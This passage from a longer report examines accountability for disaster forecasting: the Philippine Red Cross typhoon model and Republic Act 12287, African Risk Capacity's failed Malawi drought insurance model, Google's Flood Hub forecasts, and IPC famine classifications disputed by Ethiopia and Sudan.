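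The committee belonged to the same movement as the organisations it judged, which is a weakness, although its members presumably knew the work better than a court would. The outside reviewers were more independent but had less power. 510 published the model's code and volunteered the model for review by the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, but neither the centre nor a journal could stop the Red Cross from using it.

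### Acting in vain

Forecast-based financing follows a "no regret" principle. If the Red Cross acts on a forecast that reached the trigger and the typhoon then turns away, the national society does not have to return the money. Protocols with more than three days of lead time should also include a stop mechanism, which halts further spending if the forecast changes. A society can then start with cheap preparations and stop before the expensive ones.

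Each protocol includes an analysis of how acting early would affect the people it is meant to help if the disaster never came, and gives priority to actions that would benefit them anyway. In the Philippines, the Red Cross tested strengthening shelters, moving livestock and paying people to harvest abaca, a fibre plant, before the storm. A stronger shelter will still be useful in the next typhoon, but a farmer who harvests early may lose part of the crop if the storm misses, so the principle fits some actions better than others.

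The principle protects the society from a financial penalty, but the society still has to explain itself. After an activation, the validation committee asks for a revised protocol that includes an evaluation of how well the trigger worked. This is close to the fairer test of officials described earlier. But because the review follows an activation, if a typhoon wrecked a municipality without setting off the trigger, the committee might not examine the case until the protocol came up for renewal.

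The people the typhoon threatened had the weakest claim to an explanation. Residents helped to choose the early actions through workshops, focus groups and simulations, but van den Homberg and colleagues acknowledge that this was a design method that did not make anyone explicitly accountable to them. Evaluators later collected residents' views, largely because donors had asked for an evaluation. A household missing from the data might never learn that a model had considered its municipality, and so could not complain about the result.

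The article's only concrete example of affected people speaking up does not involve the model. After Typhoon Haiyan devastated the city of Tacloban in 2013, evaluations found that the weather service and the national disaster council had not clearly explained what a storm surge would do there.

### Maps that looked exact, and officials who held back

Officials could also misunderstand the model's forecasts. They received impact maps 72 hours before a typhoon's landfall and read them as exact, although an accompanying text explained the uncertainty in the weather forecast and the model's error rate. If an official passes on only the map, the next reader may not know about the uncertainty. Van den Homberg and colleagues conclude that developers should discuss their design decisions and results with users instead of waiting for questions.

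Government agencies were reluctant to adopt forecast-based financing because they would have to answer publicly for whatever went wrong. The Red Cross could promise its own societies that nobody would demand the money back, but it could not promise mayors the same about public funds. The law also gave mayors a reason to wait, because local governments could spend their Quick Response Funds, the emergency part of their disaster budgets, only after a disaster had happened. A 2019 memorandum from the national disaster council allowed earlier spending if a local government could predict that at least 15% of its population would be affected, but the provision went unused because nobody had yet specified who should make that prediction or how.

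By mid-2020, the government was not using the typhoon model. The Philippine Red Cross had not fully adopted it either, because it lacked digital data and staff and because local people had helped develop the model only sporadically. Other organisations have since used forecasts to release aid in the country. *Philippines passes landmark legislation on anticipatory action*, published by the World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, describes WFP schemes that pay cash ahead of typhoons in three regions, subject to triggers and thresholds. None of these schemes gave governors or mayors the legal authority to spend public money in response to a forecast, which had to come from legislation.

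### Republic Act No. 12287

The national disaster council called for such a law in March 2022. In an explanatory note to one of the bills, the Senate traced the proposal to Typhoon Odette. Before the typhoon, the council's risk assessment had identified six out of seven regions as high-risk. The Office of Civil Defense developed the bill with technical support from WFP, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed it on 12 September 2025. UN Philippines' *Philippines Humanitarian Country Team Welcomes Republic Act No. 12287* (2025) calls it the first law in the world to institutionalise anticipatory measures. WFP, which helped to prepare the law, is among the UN agencies that welcomed it in these terms.

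The president may declare a "State of Imminent Disaster" over any group of villages, towns, provinces or regions, on the recommendation of the National Disaster Risk Reduction and Management Council. A local chief executive may declare one within their own jurisdiction by executive order, on the recommendation of the regional disaster council.

Cebu Daily News' *State of Calamity* explains that the elected city, municipal or provincial council declares the older "state of calamity", usually after an assessment of damage and needs. Cebu City's council did so on 5 November 2025, a day after Typhoon Tino struck, which gave it access to 153 million pesos. At least nine people had already died in the city. The new declaration can come sooner, and it bears one person's signature, so a forum can easily find who made it. But a mayor has no power under the Act to issue it unless the regional council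 recommends it. If that council recommends nothing, responsibility for the delay shifts from the mayor to a committee.

A pre-disaster risk assessment by the national or a regional council must support every declaration. It has to find that the hazard's effects will be severe and that there is a lead time of three days, which may extend to five. The councils may consider local weaknesses and the chance of one hazard setting off another, which can justify a "severe" classification even when the forecast falls below the usual threshold.

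The Act defines an imminent disaster as "highly probable" without giving a numerical threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution can be worth taking at a probability of 10% or 20%, which few people would call highly probable. Read strictly, the definition would keep mayors from using the new power in some of the cases where acting early brings the greatest benefit. The lead-time condition could have a similar effect when a cyclone strengthens suddenly near the coast.

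Once a declaration is in force, the disaster councils can use public money and supplies to warn people, position rescue teams, evacuate residents (by force if necessary), distribute food and support the poorest. Spending from the local disaster funds must rise with forecast severity, lead time and expected damage, but Congress left the scale to the implementing rules. The declaration lapses when the hazard arrives.

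If a new assessment finds that the expected effects will not materialise, the council must recommend lifting the declaration immediately. The Act then provides for what is left over:

- Local governments put unspent money into a special trust fund, from which they may pay for later anticipatory action, and national agencies return theirs to the treasury.
- Social welfare offices store any food and supplies already bought.
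- Contractors receive payment for the value of the work they have done.

These provisions are close to the Red Cross principle because none of them requires anyone to repay money already spent. But the Act does not expressly protect an official who declared in good faith and was wrong, and ordinary audit rules still apply. The Act provides for paying the contractors who move residents in an evacuation, but makes no provision for residents who lose income when the typhoon misses.

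### Penalties and oversight

The Act makes it an offence to maliciously create or spread false information, including information about hazards, from "demonstrably spurious sources", or to manipulate assessment reports to support an improper declaration. An honest error in a model is not an offence. Either offence can bring a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 pesos, a prison term of between six years and a day and twelve years, or both. A public officer who commits one is permanently barred from public office. If the offender is a company, the penalty falls on the officers responsible, so a model supplier's managers could go to prison for altering results to justify a declaration.

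The second offence covers officials who exaggerate an assessment to release money, but not those who play one down to avoid a declaration. Playing one down is a crime under the Act only if it also meets the definition of malicious false information, which would be hard to prove against someone who merely wanted to calm people. De Bernardinis's reassurances in L'Aquila would probably fall outside both offences. The Act focuses on exaggeration because of corruption, since a declaration opens the budget and an official could use a false one to steal from it. But this still makes declaring legally riskier than waiting.

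Congress set up an oversight committee of five senators and five representatives, including at least one minority member from each chamber. The committee monitors how the government implements the Act and reports to Congress, which is to use the reports as a basis for new legislation. This is useful for correcting the law but slow for examining a particular decision, and the Act sets no date for the reports.

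Officials must also report to the Office of Civil Defense on declarations, spending and "estimated economic and social costs minimized". Those estimates will be hard to check, because nobody can observe the losses that early action prevented. The Act does not require agencies to count false alarms or to report on places where disaster struck without a declaration. The government could therefore collect reports of apparent successes without learning how often its forecasts were right.

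### What the Act leaves open

Under the Act, the president and local leaders "may" declare, but nobody has a clear duty to. The councils must carry out an assessment and must recommend lifting a declaration that is no longer justified. They do not have to recommend making one or explain a refusal. A Philippine governor who did nothing about a severe forecast could therefore argue, as in Mazón's case in Valencia, that there was no legal duty to act. The country's 2010 disaster law still punishes dereliction of duty that leads to deaths, but a prosecutor would first have to show that the governor had a duty to declare.

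The Act also gives little guidance on which forecasts the councils can use. The national council must use "recognized and adopted" methods of risk assessment, with input from the government agencies mandated to do this work. It is unclear who recognises a method and what evidence of accuracy it needs. A mandated agency could presumably adopt a machine-learning model such as 510's for use in an assessment, and would then be the natural body to answer for the model's errors. If officials consulted the model informally, its predictions might influence the assessment without being mentioned. Outsiders could struggle to discover this, because the Act does not require the councils to publish their assessments.

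Congress left some of these details to implementing rules, which the national disaster council had to issue by 11 November 2025, sixty days after the law's approval. Manila Bulletin's *OCD finalizes IRR of Imminent Disaster Act* (2025) reported on 25 October that the Office of Civil Defense had finished drafting them after a five-day workshop with other agencies and charities. The office's head, Harold Cabreros, said that the Act would allow action "based on predefined triggers". The Act contains no triggers, only an assessment followed by a discretionary decision, so whether a future governor can point to a threshold agreed in advance, as the Red Cross could, depends on the rules.

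### The first fourteen months

The law was tested before the sixty days were up. Typhoon Tino, known internationally as Kalmaegi, struck the central islands on 4 November 2025. Forecasters expected a second and possibly stronger storm, Uwan (Fung-wong), to reach the north early the following week, so the government had several days' notice of a severe hazard. Marcos declared a state of national calamity instead, citing both the areas that Tino had hit and those that Uwan would hit, according to Cebu Daily News' *Marcos OKs national calamity due to Tino, looming super typhoon*. The official death toll from Tino then stood at 114. AP's *Super typhoon threatens the Philippines, still reeling from recent storm* reported that it had risen to at least 204 by the time Uwan neared the coast.

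The older power had practical advantages. One declaration could cover both storms and was to last a year (Cebu Daily News, *‘One-year state of national calamity’ in effect*), whereas a state of imminent disaster would have ended when Uwan arrived. The proclamation may also have reduced the need for the new power in the areas it covered, because officials there already had faster access to calamity funds.

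Officials also did not need the new declaration to move people. The Department of the Interior and Local Government (DILG) said local authorities evacuated more than 1.6 million people during Uwan. It credited the evacuations with preventing more deaths, which is plausible, but the department supervises the officials it was praising.

In August 2026, Xinhua's *88 areas in Philippines declare state of calamity* (2026) reported that 88 cities and municipalities had declared a calamity over monsoon rain and tropical cyclones. More than half the villages in Pampanga, north of Manila, were still under water. According to the Daily Tribune's *PH disaster law draws ASEAN interest* (2026), Cabreros recommended the Act a month later to ministers from other Southeast Asian countries and thought some of those countries would study it for their own laws.

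The next large forecast was for drought. By October 2026 the government expected a very strong El Niño to last into the first half of 2027. El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that tends to bring dry weather to the Philippines. The Daily Tribune's *OCD prepares El Niño action plan amid ‘Very Strong’ forecast* (2026) describes agencies distributing hardy seeds, cash and water equipment under an existing action plan. Aid to the affected regions came to 76.4 million pesos, against agricultural damage of 6.87 billion by late September, or about one peso for every ninety lost. When asked when a province should declare a calamity, the civil defence spokesman listed water shortages, falling river levels and drying soil, which are signs that a drought has begun.

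The Act lists drought among its hazards, but its procedures suit typhoons better. A lead time of three to five days is of little use for a hazard that develops over months. The declaration ends when the hazard occurs, and it is hard to say on what day a drought does. By the time officials agree that a drought is severe, it may no longer be imminent.

In November 2026 Leila de Lima, a member of the House of Representatives, filed a resolution urging Marcos to declare a state of calamity in the worst-affected municipalities. The Daily Tribune's *De Lima seeks state of calamity declaration over El Niño* (2026) quotes its call for a timely declaration of either calamity or imminent disaster, "as warranted under existing laws". Damage had reached 9.9 billion pesos. The government had released 17.3 billion of the 39.82 billion pesos in its national disaster fund by late September, so a shortage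 of money doesn't explain the lack of a declaration, although it would be prudent to keep some for the rest of the typhoon season. De Lima wanted the money released quickly and without "strengthening patronage". The resolution raises the question of a declaration publicly, but it cannot compel the president to act, and the Act does not require him to answer.

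## Models run from outside: drought insurance in Malawi and Google's flood forecasts

The Philippine Red Cross helped design the typhoon model used to release its money, but many governments rely on models that others built, own and run. In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance whose payout depended on the insurer's own model, and officials in about 150 countries can now look up river forecasts that Google makes with machine learning. The insurer's model used fixed rules written by its designers, not machine learning. An expert could in principle have followed every step, yet nobody corrected the model's worst mistake until the harvest had failed.

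### Malawi's drought policy

The African Union set up African Risk Capacity (ARC) in 2012 to help its members prepare for weather disasters. ARC's insurance company, based in Bermuda with capital from Britain and Germany, sells drought cover to governments. Reeves (2017) investigated Malawi's insurance policy in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance. ARC and the Malawian government had a chance to comment on the draft, and ARC's account matches the report on most technical facts.

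ARC's model, Africa RiskView, treated the growing season as starting once a ten-day period had brought 20 millimetres of rain. For each later ten-day period, it compared satellite estimates of rainfall with the water that maize needed at that age, and carried up to 50 millimetres of any surplus into the next period. The result was an index of how well the season's rain had met the crop's needs. If a district's index fell below the median of the last five seasons, the model used data on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought had affected. It then converted that number into the cost of helping them.

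Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015/16 season. ARC would pay out if the modelled number of people affected exceeded 1.39 million and the modelled cost exceeded $58.58 million, or about $42 a person. Reeves calculates that the payout would have been about 27% of the cost above the threshold, up to a maximum of $30 million. It would have reached that maximum at a modelled cost of about $170 million, or roughly four million people affected.

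In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency over the drought. In May a national assessment committee, working with UN agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid before March 2017. The model's estimate was 20,594, all in two central districts, so ARC paid nothing. The committee's field studies, though, had found the worst hunger in the south.

The committee counted everyone who would be short of food, whatever the cause, while the model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's rain. Floods and drought had already damaged the 2015 harvest and left the national grain reserve almost empty. But this difference in scope cannot plausibly explain why one estimate was more than 300 times the other.

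### The wrong maize

ARC investigated the discrepancy with researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who helped survey farming households. In a statement of 14 November 2016, African Risk Capacity (2016) explained that the model assumed maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, while farmers had increasingly switched to a variety that takes 90. According to Reeves, about 60% of the maize planted that year was the faster kind. A short-season crop has less time to recover from a dry spell that comes when it most needs water, and the 2015/16 rains were especially bad for it. After ARC changed the maize setting, the model's estimate rose to about two million people, enough to trigger a payout.

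Reeves found other weak points, several of them in a closed-door presentation by ARC.

| Setting or omission in Malawi's model | Why it mattered in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Planting began after 20 mm of rain in ten days, even if a dry spell followed | ARC conceded that this was a risky assumption |
| "Normal" meant the median of the last five seasons | Most of those seasons had been dry, so only two districts counted as below normal |
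| Temperature had no effect on the crop's water use | Heat would have left the maize shorter of water than the model estimated |
| Damage from earlier seasons did not count | Many households had not recovered from 2015 |
| Food prices did not count | By May, maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for the season |

The five-season benchmark is a particular problem for a drought policy. After several dry years the model treats dryness as normal, so a country becomes less likely to receive a payout just as its reserves run out.

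Accounts differ on who was responsible for the maize setting, which makes this a problem of many hands even with only two organisations involved. ARC's statement describes the model as "originally customised by Malawi", and the chair of its insurance company said the case showed that "national input data" needed more careful validation. Reeves reports that ARC and the government had agreed on the setting together. VOA reported that ARC rejected ActionAid's criticisms and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to customise the model.

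Both the government and ARC had reason to question the model's crop settings. The government was subsidising hybrid seed, some of it fast-maturing, while its insurance assumed that farmers were growing something else. ARC told Reeves that nobody then had the data to show that the old figures were out of date. Its interim analysis gave another explanation, that the team had concentrated on making the model reproduce past droughts. A model set to the crop that farmers used to grow can do that very well. Because ARC understood the model and sold insurance based on it, it had the stronger duty to ask whether the settings were current.

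The government was also poorly placed to check the work of African Risk Capacity (ARC). ARC says governments use their customised version of the model to simulate losses and choose how much cover to buy. A ministry using a faulty model will therefore misjudge the value of the policy as well as the size of the drought. Malawian experts who dealt with ARC had repeatedly asked for more training in the model. Officials told Reeves that they had advised against the purchase and had entered the talks believing that the World Bank would pay the premium.

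### A late payment and no appeal

ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing decisions not to pay. Accounts differ on how the decision changed. A senior Malawian official said that ARC's staff had refused to review it, so the government had to go to the board. A Malawian newspaper reported in September that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. ARC said that the two sides had not negotiated and had only agreed to change the reference crop. But Reeves notes that ARC had earlier found that changing the reference maize would not be enough to trigger a payout, so outsiders had some reason to wonder how the later figure was reached.

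ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November 2016, under an amended policy, and Malawi received it in January 2017. Malawi had planned for a payout in May, so that food distribution could begin by August. The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout* reported that officials attributed the delay to the model. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response, and the government did not renew the policy for the next season.

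Reopening the case was fair to Malawi, but it depended on ARC's goodwill and on pressure from journalists and campaigners. Germany, which had helped fund ARC, insisted publicly that the case should not set a precedent for negotiating payouts after a country had failed to meet the agreed conditions. Its concern was reasonable because reinsurers had taken on more than half of ARC's risk that year and would charge more if governments could renegotiate after a bad harvest. A written appeal procedure, with a deadline and agreed grounds such as a factual error in the inputs, would have addressed that concern and spared Malawi from having to lobby.

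The farmers, who could have told the modellers which maize they grew, had no part in this. Reeves held discussions in villages in two districts, where people knew nothing about ARC's policy.

ARC has since checked its model more regularly. According to African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021), it validates the model in each country after every insured season by comparing the estimates with information from the ground and from outside sources. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk facility at the World Bank, also tested how much the model's estimates for Malawian maize and two other cases shifted when its inputs changed. That outside study was preliminary, based on a five-day mission, and came after the failure.

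### Bad luck or a bad model

Insurers use the term basis risk for a mismatch between what a scheme does and what the disaster required. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two kinds. Type I is the uncertainty of a single event, which produces false alarms and missed events even when forecasts are calibrated. Type II is error in the model itself, which makes the stated probabilities wrong and does not even out over many events as Type I errors do.

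If a miss was bad luck, the people running the scheme only have to explain the odds and show that the threshold was sensible. If the model was wrong, somebody has to explain a choice of data or method and correct it. The people running the scheme therefore have an incentive to blame luck.

Thompson and Gibbins do not put Malawi in either category, but the maize setting fits Type II, because it would have distorted the estimate in any year with similar rains. In its presentation, ARC leaned towards bad luck as the explanation, arguing that the model's errors usually cancel out but that in Malawi a "perfect storm" had pushed them all in the same direction. That may be true, but somebody could still have looked for the individual errors.

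Malawi's payout record would take too long to reveal an error in the model. The policy covered a drought that comes about once in five years. If the model were right and each year independent of the last, Malawi would have about an 11% chance of going ten years without a payout. That chance would fall below 5% only at fourteen years, and by then the climate and the seed would both have changed. ARC and the university found the error much faster by asking farmers what they had planted.

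The two kinds of error also affect different people. An insurer that covers many countries can spread Type I losses across them and can deal with Type II errors by revising the model when contracts are renewed. A village suffers one drought at a time and cannot offset a missed payout with a correct one elsewhere. Governments are in both positions because they manage a budget and answer to villagers.

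Many users cannot tell the two kinds apart because they never test the forecasts. Thompson and Gibbins's respondents described schemes that choose a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation, without routinely checking how well it predicts the thing they must act on. Several said they had no staff to check. One interviewee said of a commercial model that another model might give a different answer and nobody would know which was better. The interviewee took some comfort from an insurer having accepted the risk, reasoning that somebody with technical skill must have approved it. Malawi had the same reassurance, since reinsurers wanted three times as much of ARC's risk that year as it had to sell, but their interest showed only that they expected to make money from the policies.

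### Simple triggers and accurate ones

Practitioners told Thompson and Gibbins that they would usually prefer a simple trigger that people understand to a more accurate one that only specialists can follow. One said accuracy had become an obsession, so when anything goes wrong "the forecast and the trigger get blamed because people don't understand it". Another had knowingly chosen a scheme with more basis risk because client governments did not understand models that estimate losses.

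In an earlier, simpler four-year scheme supported by Britain and the World Bank, Malawi's government bought contracts that would pay out if a national drought index crossed a threshold. They never paid out, despite droughts, because enough rain always fell somewhere in the country to keep the average up. The flaw in the average was easy to see, but it left farmers no better protected than the maize setting did.

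A simple measure can also be hard to determine. Thompson and Gibbins describe a bond meant to pay Mexico based on a hurricane's central air pressure. The bond paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and only part of its value after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, unofficial readings by an amateur storm chaser significantly influenced the final pressure estimate. A forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center had not signed any such contract, but his judgments could affect the payouts. He said he had deliberately not looked at the terms of these bonds, so that he could judge the weather without thinking about the money.

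For some hazards, including drought, the simplest adequate model may be too complicated for the people who have to use it. Thompson and Gibbins see two options. Users and technical experts can design the scheme together, or the designers can move more of the decision into the model, which then gives officials specific advice, such as where to send supplies. They warn that the second option takes power from human decision-makers and gives it to models that may lack information about the local context and may not "be able to take responsibility for the decision taken".

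Other funds leave the decision to people. The Start Fund, which charities use for emergencies, relies on a committee with rotating members, who can weigh political conditions or respond to a threat that nobody can model, such as a rise in people fleeing across a border. The committee may be slower and less consistent, but a member can explain why it acted. Large insurance schemes cannot easily work this way, because investors want a measurable trigger written into the contract. Malawi's officials therefore had no formal say in whether the country was in drought under its own policy, even though the drought was obvious to people there.

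### How Google forecasts rivers without gauges

A conventional river forecast depends on a gauge, a station that has measured the river for years, and many rivers in poorer countries have none. Google trains a single model on rivers with gauges and applies it everywhere. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), a preprint written entirely by Google employees, describes the version now behind Flood Hub, Google's public flood map.

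The model is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that keeps a running summary of earlier inputs. This suits rivers because today's flow depends on months of rain and snow. For each river basin, the network receives 92 fixed characteristics, including slope, soil and forest cover, and a year of daily weather. It also receives weather forecasts for the coming week, some from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. It then predicts the average flow on each day up to seven days ahead. For an ungauged river, it relies on how basins with similar characteristics responded to rain in the training data.

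To measure how well this works, the team treated some gauged rivers as ungauged by withholding their data from training. It scored the forecasts with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error from always predicting the river's average flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Seven days ahead, the median score was 0.64 for rivers whose gauges were in the training data and 0.48 for those whose gauges were withheld. These scores mean that the typical error was about 60% and 72%, respectively, of the error from always predicting the average.

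On rivers with gauges in the training data, the new model's forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the previous version's estimates for the same day. On rivers without them, the gain in lead time was one day. The forecasts outperformed two established global systems but did worse in dry regions, where rivers rise suddenly and forecasts depend heavily on getting the rainfall right. GraphCast improved the forecasts' timing but smoothed out some of the variation, so they could underestimate the peaks that cause floods.

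A disaster official should also note that the scores measure how closely the forecast followed the river through dry and wet weeks, and do not include the number of missed floods or false alarms. The main comparison used 1,222 basins, while Google's *Which countries are covered by the forecasts?* lists current coverage of more than 240,000 locations in roughly 150 countries, including Malawi, Libya and the Philippines. That is about one test basin for every 200 locations.

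Google acknowledges the difference in quality. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* introduced a separate layer for experts, with forecasts for places where nobody has been able to validate the model. The layer is useful to researchers, but an official with no other forecast might use it too.

In 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities, which often happen far from any river gauge. *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the company had used AI to extract records of past floods from news stories. Towns that journalists rarely visit are probably under-represented in those records. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* explains that the model gives the chance of a flood within 24 hours for squares 20 kilometres wide, and that it cannot predict floods from dam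 or levee failures. The model might have flagged Storm Daniel's rain over Derna, but it could not have warned that the dams would burst.

### One official voice

Google labels Flood Hub's flood conditions as approximate and "for informational purposes only", and tells users to check official sources. Google's *Flood forecasting resources* offers the data under an open licence that lets others reuse it with credit, although access through Google's programming interface is mainly for non-commercial use. The page presents the service as support for national weather and water agencies. A government that acts on a Flood Hub forecast is therefore using free information that Google does not promise is accurate.

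The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, has long held that each country should have a single official voice for severe weather warnings, normally its national weather service. If two sources disagree, people may lose time deciding which to believe, or choose the more convenient one. Valencia's residents faced that choice when their regional president played down the storm. With one official source, a forum also knows whom to summon after a disaster.

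When Flood Hub arrived in New Zealand, the country's emergency agency told the NZ Herald that the national forecaster, MetService, was the government's official provider of severe weather warnings, and that local civil defence groups issued flood warnings. Google said it would offer its alert data to the authorities before sending alerts to individuals. In 2021, it had sent 115 million flood notifications to 23 million people in other countries.

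A weather service can still use an outside AI model to prepare its own warnings. Cohen and colleagues support the WMO's Integrated Processing and Prediction System as a way to pass global forecasts like Google's down to national services. The forecaster who issues the warning would then answer for relying on the model, and would need some idea of how well it performs on local rivers. Google has published its model code, so a service with skilled staff and local river records could test it. Services without gauges are the most likely to need the forecasts but have nothing to test the model against.

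The principle is weakest where the official source of warnings is weak, or where the government wants it to stay quiet. In those places, a public forecast from abroad gives residents and journalists evidence they can use to challenge the authorities. It seems better to hold the official source responsible for warnings while letting others publish forecasts.

### Who would explain a miss in Myanmar

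Myanmar is an example of an outside forecast entering disaster work without passing through the national weather service. Yossi Matias, who led Google's crisis response work, told the NZ Herald that the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) had built Google's forecasts into its disaster alerting system while Flood Hub was being introduced in Myanmar. WFP also used them, alongside other sources, in a report it issued during Cyclone Mocha in 2023. Matias did not say what anyone did on the ground as a result, so this is evidence that the forecasts reached a relief agency, but not that they saved lives.

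If the forecasts had shown little danger on a river that then flooded a town, and WFP had sent its supplies elsewhere, residents could have asked several organisations for an explanation but would have had little power over any of them.

- **Google** made the forecast, but had warned users not to treat it as their only source and had no agreement with the town. Hydrologists could question its methods in a journal. They could also consult its public archive of past forecasts, although Google reconstructed some of these afterwards, so they may differ from what WFP saw that day.
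- **WFP** chose to use the forecast and decided where the supplies went, which makes it the best candidate to explain the decision. It answers mainly to the governments that fund and oversee it, and UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts.
- **The national weather service** had the duty to warn, but could truthfully say that the forecast was not its own. The military had seized power in 2021, and there was no elected parliament in 2023 to summon anyone.

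Malawi had one advantage over users of free forecasts. It had bought a policy from an organisation it belonged to, so even without a formal appeal it could take its complaint there and point to a contract and a sum it thought it was owed. A weather service can create a similar relationship by getting Flood Hub's forecasts through a supplier. Google names two, the Dutch research institute Deltares and the Japanese forecasting company WNI, which pass the forecasts to their own clients. A client can at least contact its supplier when a forecast misses a flood, though what the supplier must then do depends on the contract.

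## Famine and conflict forecasts in states that dispute them

Malawi's government complained that a foreign model had underestimated how many people were hungry. The governments of Ethiopia and Sudan complained that the world's main hunger monitor had overestimated the number. Both were fighting wars at home and could keep surveyors and aid convoys out of the regions concerned. The figures these two governments disputed came from surveys and expert judgement, not AI, but the disputes show what can happen when a warning embarrasses the government that should act on it.

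### How a committee finds famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) rates hunger on a scale from Phase 1, minimal, to Phase 5, famine. According to Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*, 19 aid and intergovernmental organisations oversee it and Western governments fund it. The IPC (2024) classifies an area as in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. If there is clear evidence for only two of these thresholds, analysts can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" when they judge that the area has probably crossed the third.

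1. UN agencies, charities and the national government collect data on prices, harvests, displacement, malnutrition and deaths.
2. A technical working group, usually headed by that government, agrees on a phase for each area.
3. A famine review begins if the group finds famine or cannot agree, if the IPC's central office is concerned, or if a partner organisation asks for one.
4. The Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent specialists, examines the evidence and publishes its conclusion.
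5. A government or a UN body may then declare a famine. The IPC itself only classifies.

The IPC gives governments the chair because relief work goes better with their support. A government with a seat in the group can also correct mistakes before publication, and it will find it harder to disown a result it helped to reach. But when a group works by consensus, its chair has many ways to delay.

The IPC issues warnings of a "risk of famine" for worst-case scenarios that have a realistic chance of happening but are not the most likely outcome. It attaches no number to that chance, so nobody can later check whether its warnings are calibrated. Such a warning does not start a famine review.

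### Tigray, 2021

War began in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020, just as farmers were starting the main harvest. IPC's *5.5 Million People in Tigray and Neighbouring Zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021) put 353,000 people in Phase 5 in May and June 2021, the most in any country since Somalia's famine of 2011. It classified no area as in famine because the share of people in Phase 5 did not exceed 10% anywhere. But Mark Lowcock, the UN's aid chief, said, "There is famine now in Tigray," as reported in The Algemeiner's *About 350,000 People in Ethiopia's Tigray in Famine* (2021).

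The day before the analysis came out, the head of Ethiopia's disaster committee said "We don't have any food shortage" (CGTN, 2021). According to The New Arab, the government objected more specifically to the survey methods and to the lack of transparency and consultation with the authorities. The objection to the methods had some substance, because the analysts relied on telephone interviews and on a survey of newly displaced people that was not statistically representative. However, telephone surveys tend to miss the poorest households, so they may well have understated the hunger. In the worst-hit areas, around a third of households reported eating one meal a day.

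The IPC forecast that about 401,000 people would be in Phase 5 by September, assuming aid reached 60% of the population. It warned that most of Tigray would be at risk of famine if the fighting spread or aid failed to arrive. In July the Famine Review Committee found a medium to high risk of famine in three of the four scenarios it considered for the rest of the year, according to the Food Security Information Network (FSIN).

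Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024) reports that Ethiopia then stopped working with the IPC. Tigray does not appear in the IPC's list of famines confirmed up to October 2024. Without the surveys, an outsider cannot tell whether no area crossed the thresholds or nobody was able to measure whether any did.

### Sudan, from 2024

Sudan's army-backed government has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. That August the IPC put the area around El Fasher, in Darfur, in Phase 4, one step short of famine, and predicted an improvement to Phase 3 after the harvest. The harvest was poor, and the fighting drove thousands more people from their farms. Daniel Maxwell, a member of the review committee, told Reuters that the IPC's methods had focused on weather and economics and given too little weight to conflict.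 Sudan's government could therefore point to a bad forecast, although that forecast was too optimistic.

In January 2024 the charity Médecins Sans Frontières screened children in Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher for about 500,000 displaced people, and found nearly a quarter acutely malnourished. Reuters gives the famine threshold for this kind of screening as 15%; the threshold is 30% when surveyors compare children's weight with their height.

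Sudan's government headed the working group and refused to accept MSF's survey. The head of North Darfur's health ministry told Reuters that MSF had exaggerated, because aid organisations "complain to the world to get more support". Diplomats offered another explanation for the refusal, that a famine finding would increase pressure on the government to let aid into areas held by the RSF. The group missed its May deadline. Its June report listed Zamzam among 14 areas at risk of famine and left out the survey.

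The deadlock ended when FEWS NET, another member of the system, requested a review on the day the June report appeared. FEWS NET, a famine-warning network financed by the United States, had concluded on its own that Zamzam was in famine. The committee found MSF's data statistically valid and also used satellite images, analysed by Reuters, that showed graveyards expanding around the camp. On 1 August it confirmed famine, nearly seven months after MSF's survey. MSF had estimated in February that 13 children were dying in the camp every day.

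The IPC then changed its rules. Its own experts now take over an analysis within two weeks when evidence points to famine and a government interferes or delays. Sudan had briefly halted the working group's analysis in October 2024. The committee found that the group again left out key malnutrition data when work resumed, according to Reuters' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*.

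On 23 December the agriculture minister withdrew from the IPC system, accusing it of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". His letter complained that the IPC lacked current malnutrition data and could not collect reliable information in RSF territory. The next day the IPC reported famine in five areas, affecting 638,000 people according to The News International. JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports that the foreign ministry "categorically" rejected this and called the analysis speculative because it lacked field data. Data from a war zone are certainly thin, but the government's complaint was weak because it had refused to use the best survey available.

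Human Rights Watch (2024) found that a UN food convoy took almost five months to reach Zamzam after the famine was confirmed in August. UN relief agencies cross a border only with the consent of the government the UN recognises, so the government that disputed the finding also controlled much of the response.

The IPC has since analysed Sudan from outside the country, with incomplete information. In November 2025 the IPC (2025) confirmed famine in El Fasher and in Kadugli, a besieged town in the south. It thought conditions in nearby Dilling were similar but lacked the data to classify them. An alert from the IPC (2026) acknowledged that by December malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in Um Baru and Kernoi, two districts that were not among the 20 areas the IPC had flagged as at risk in September.

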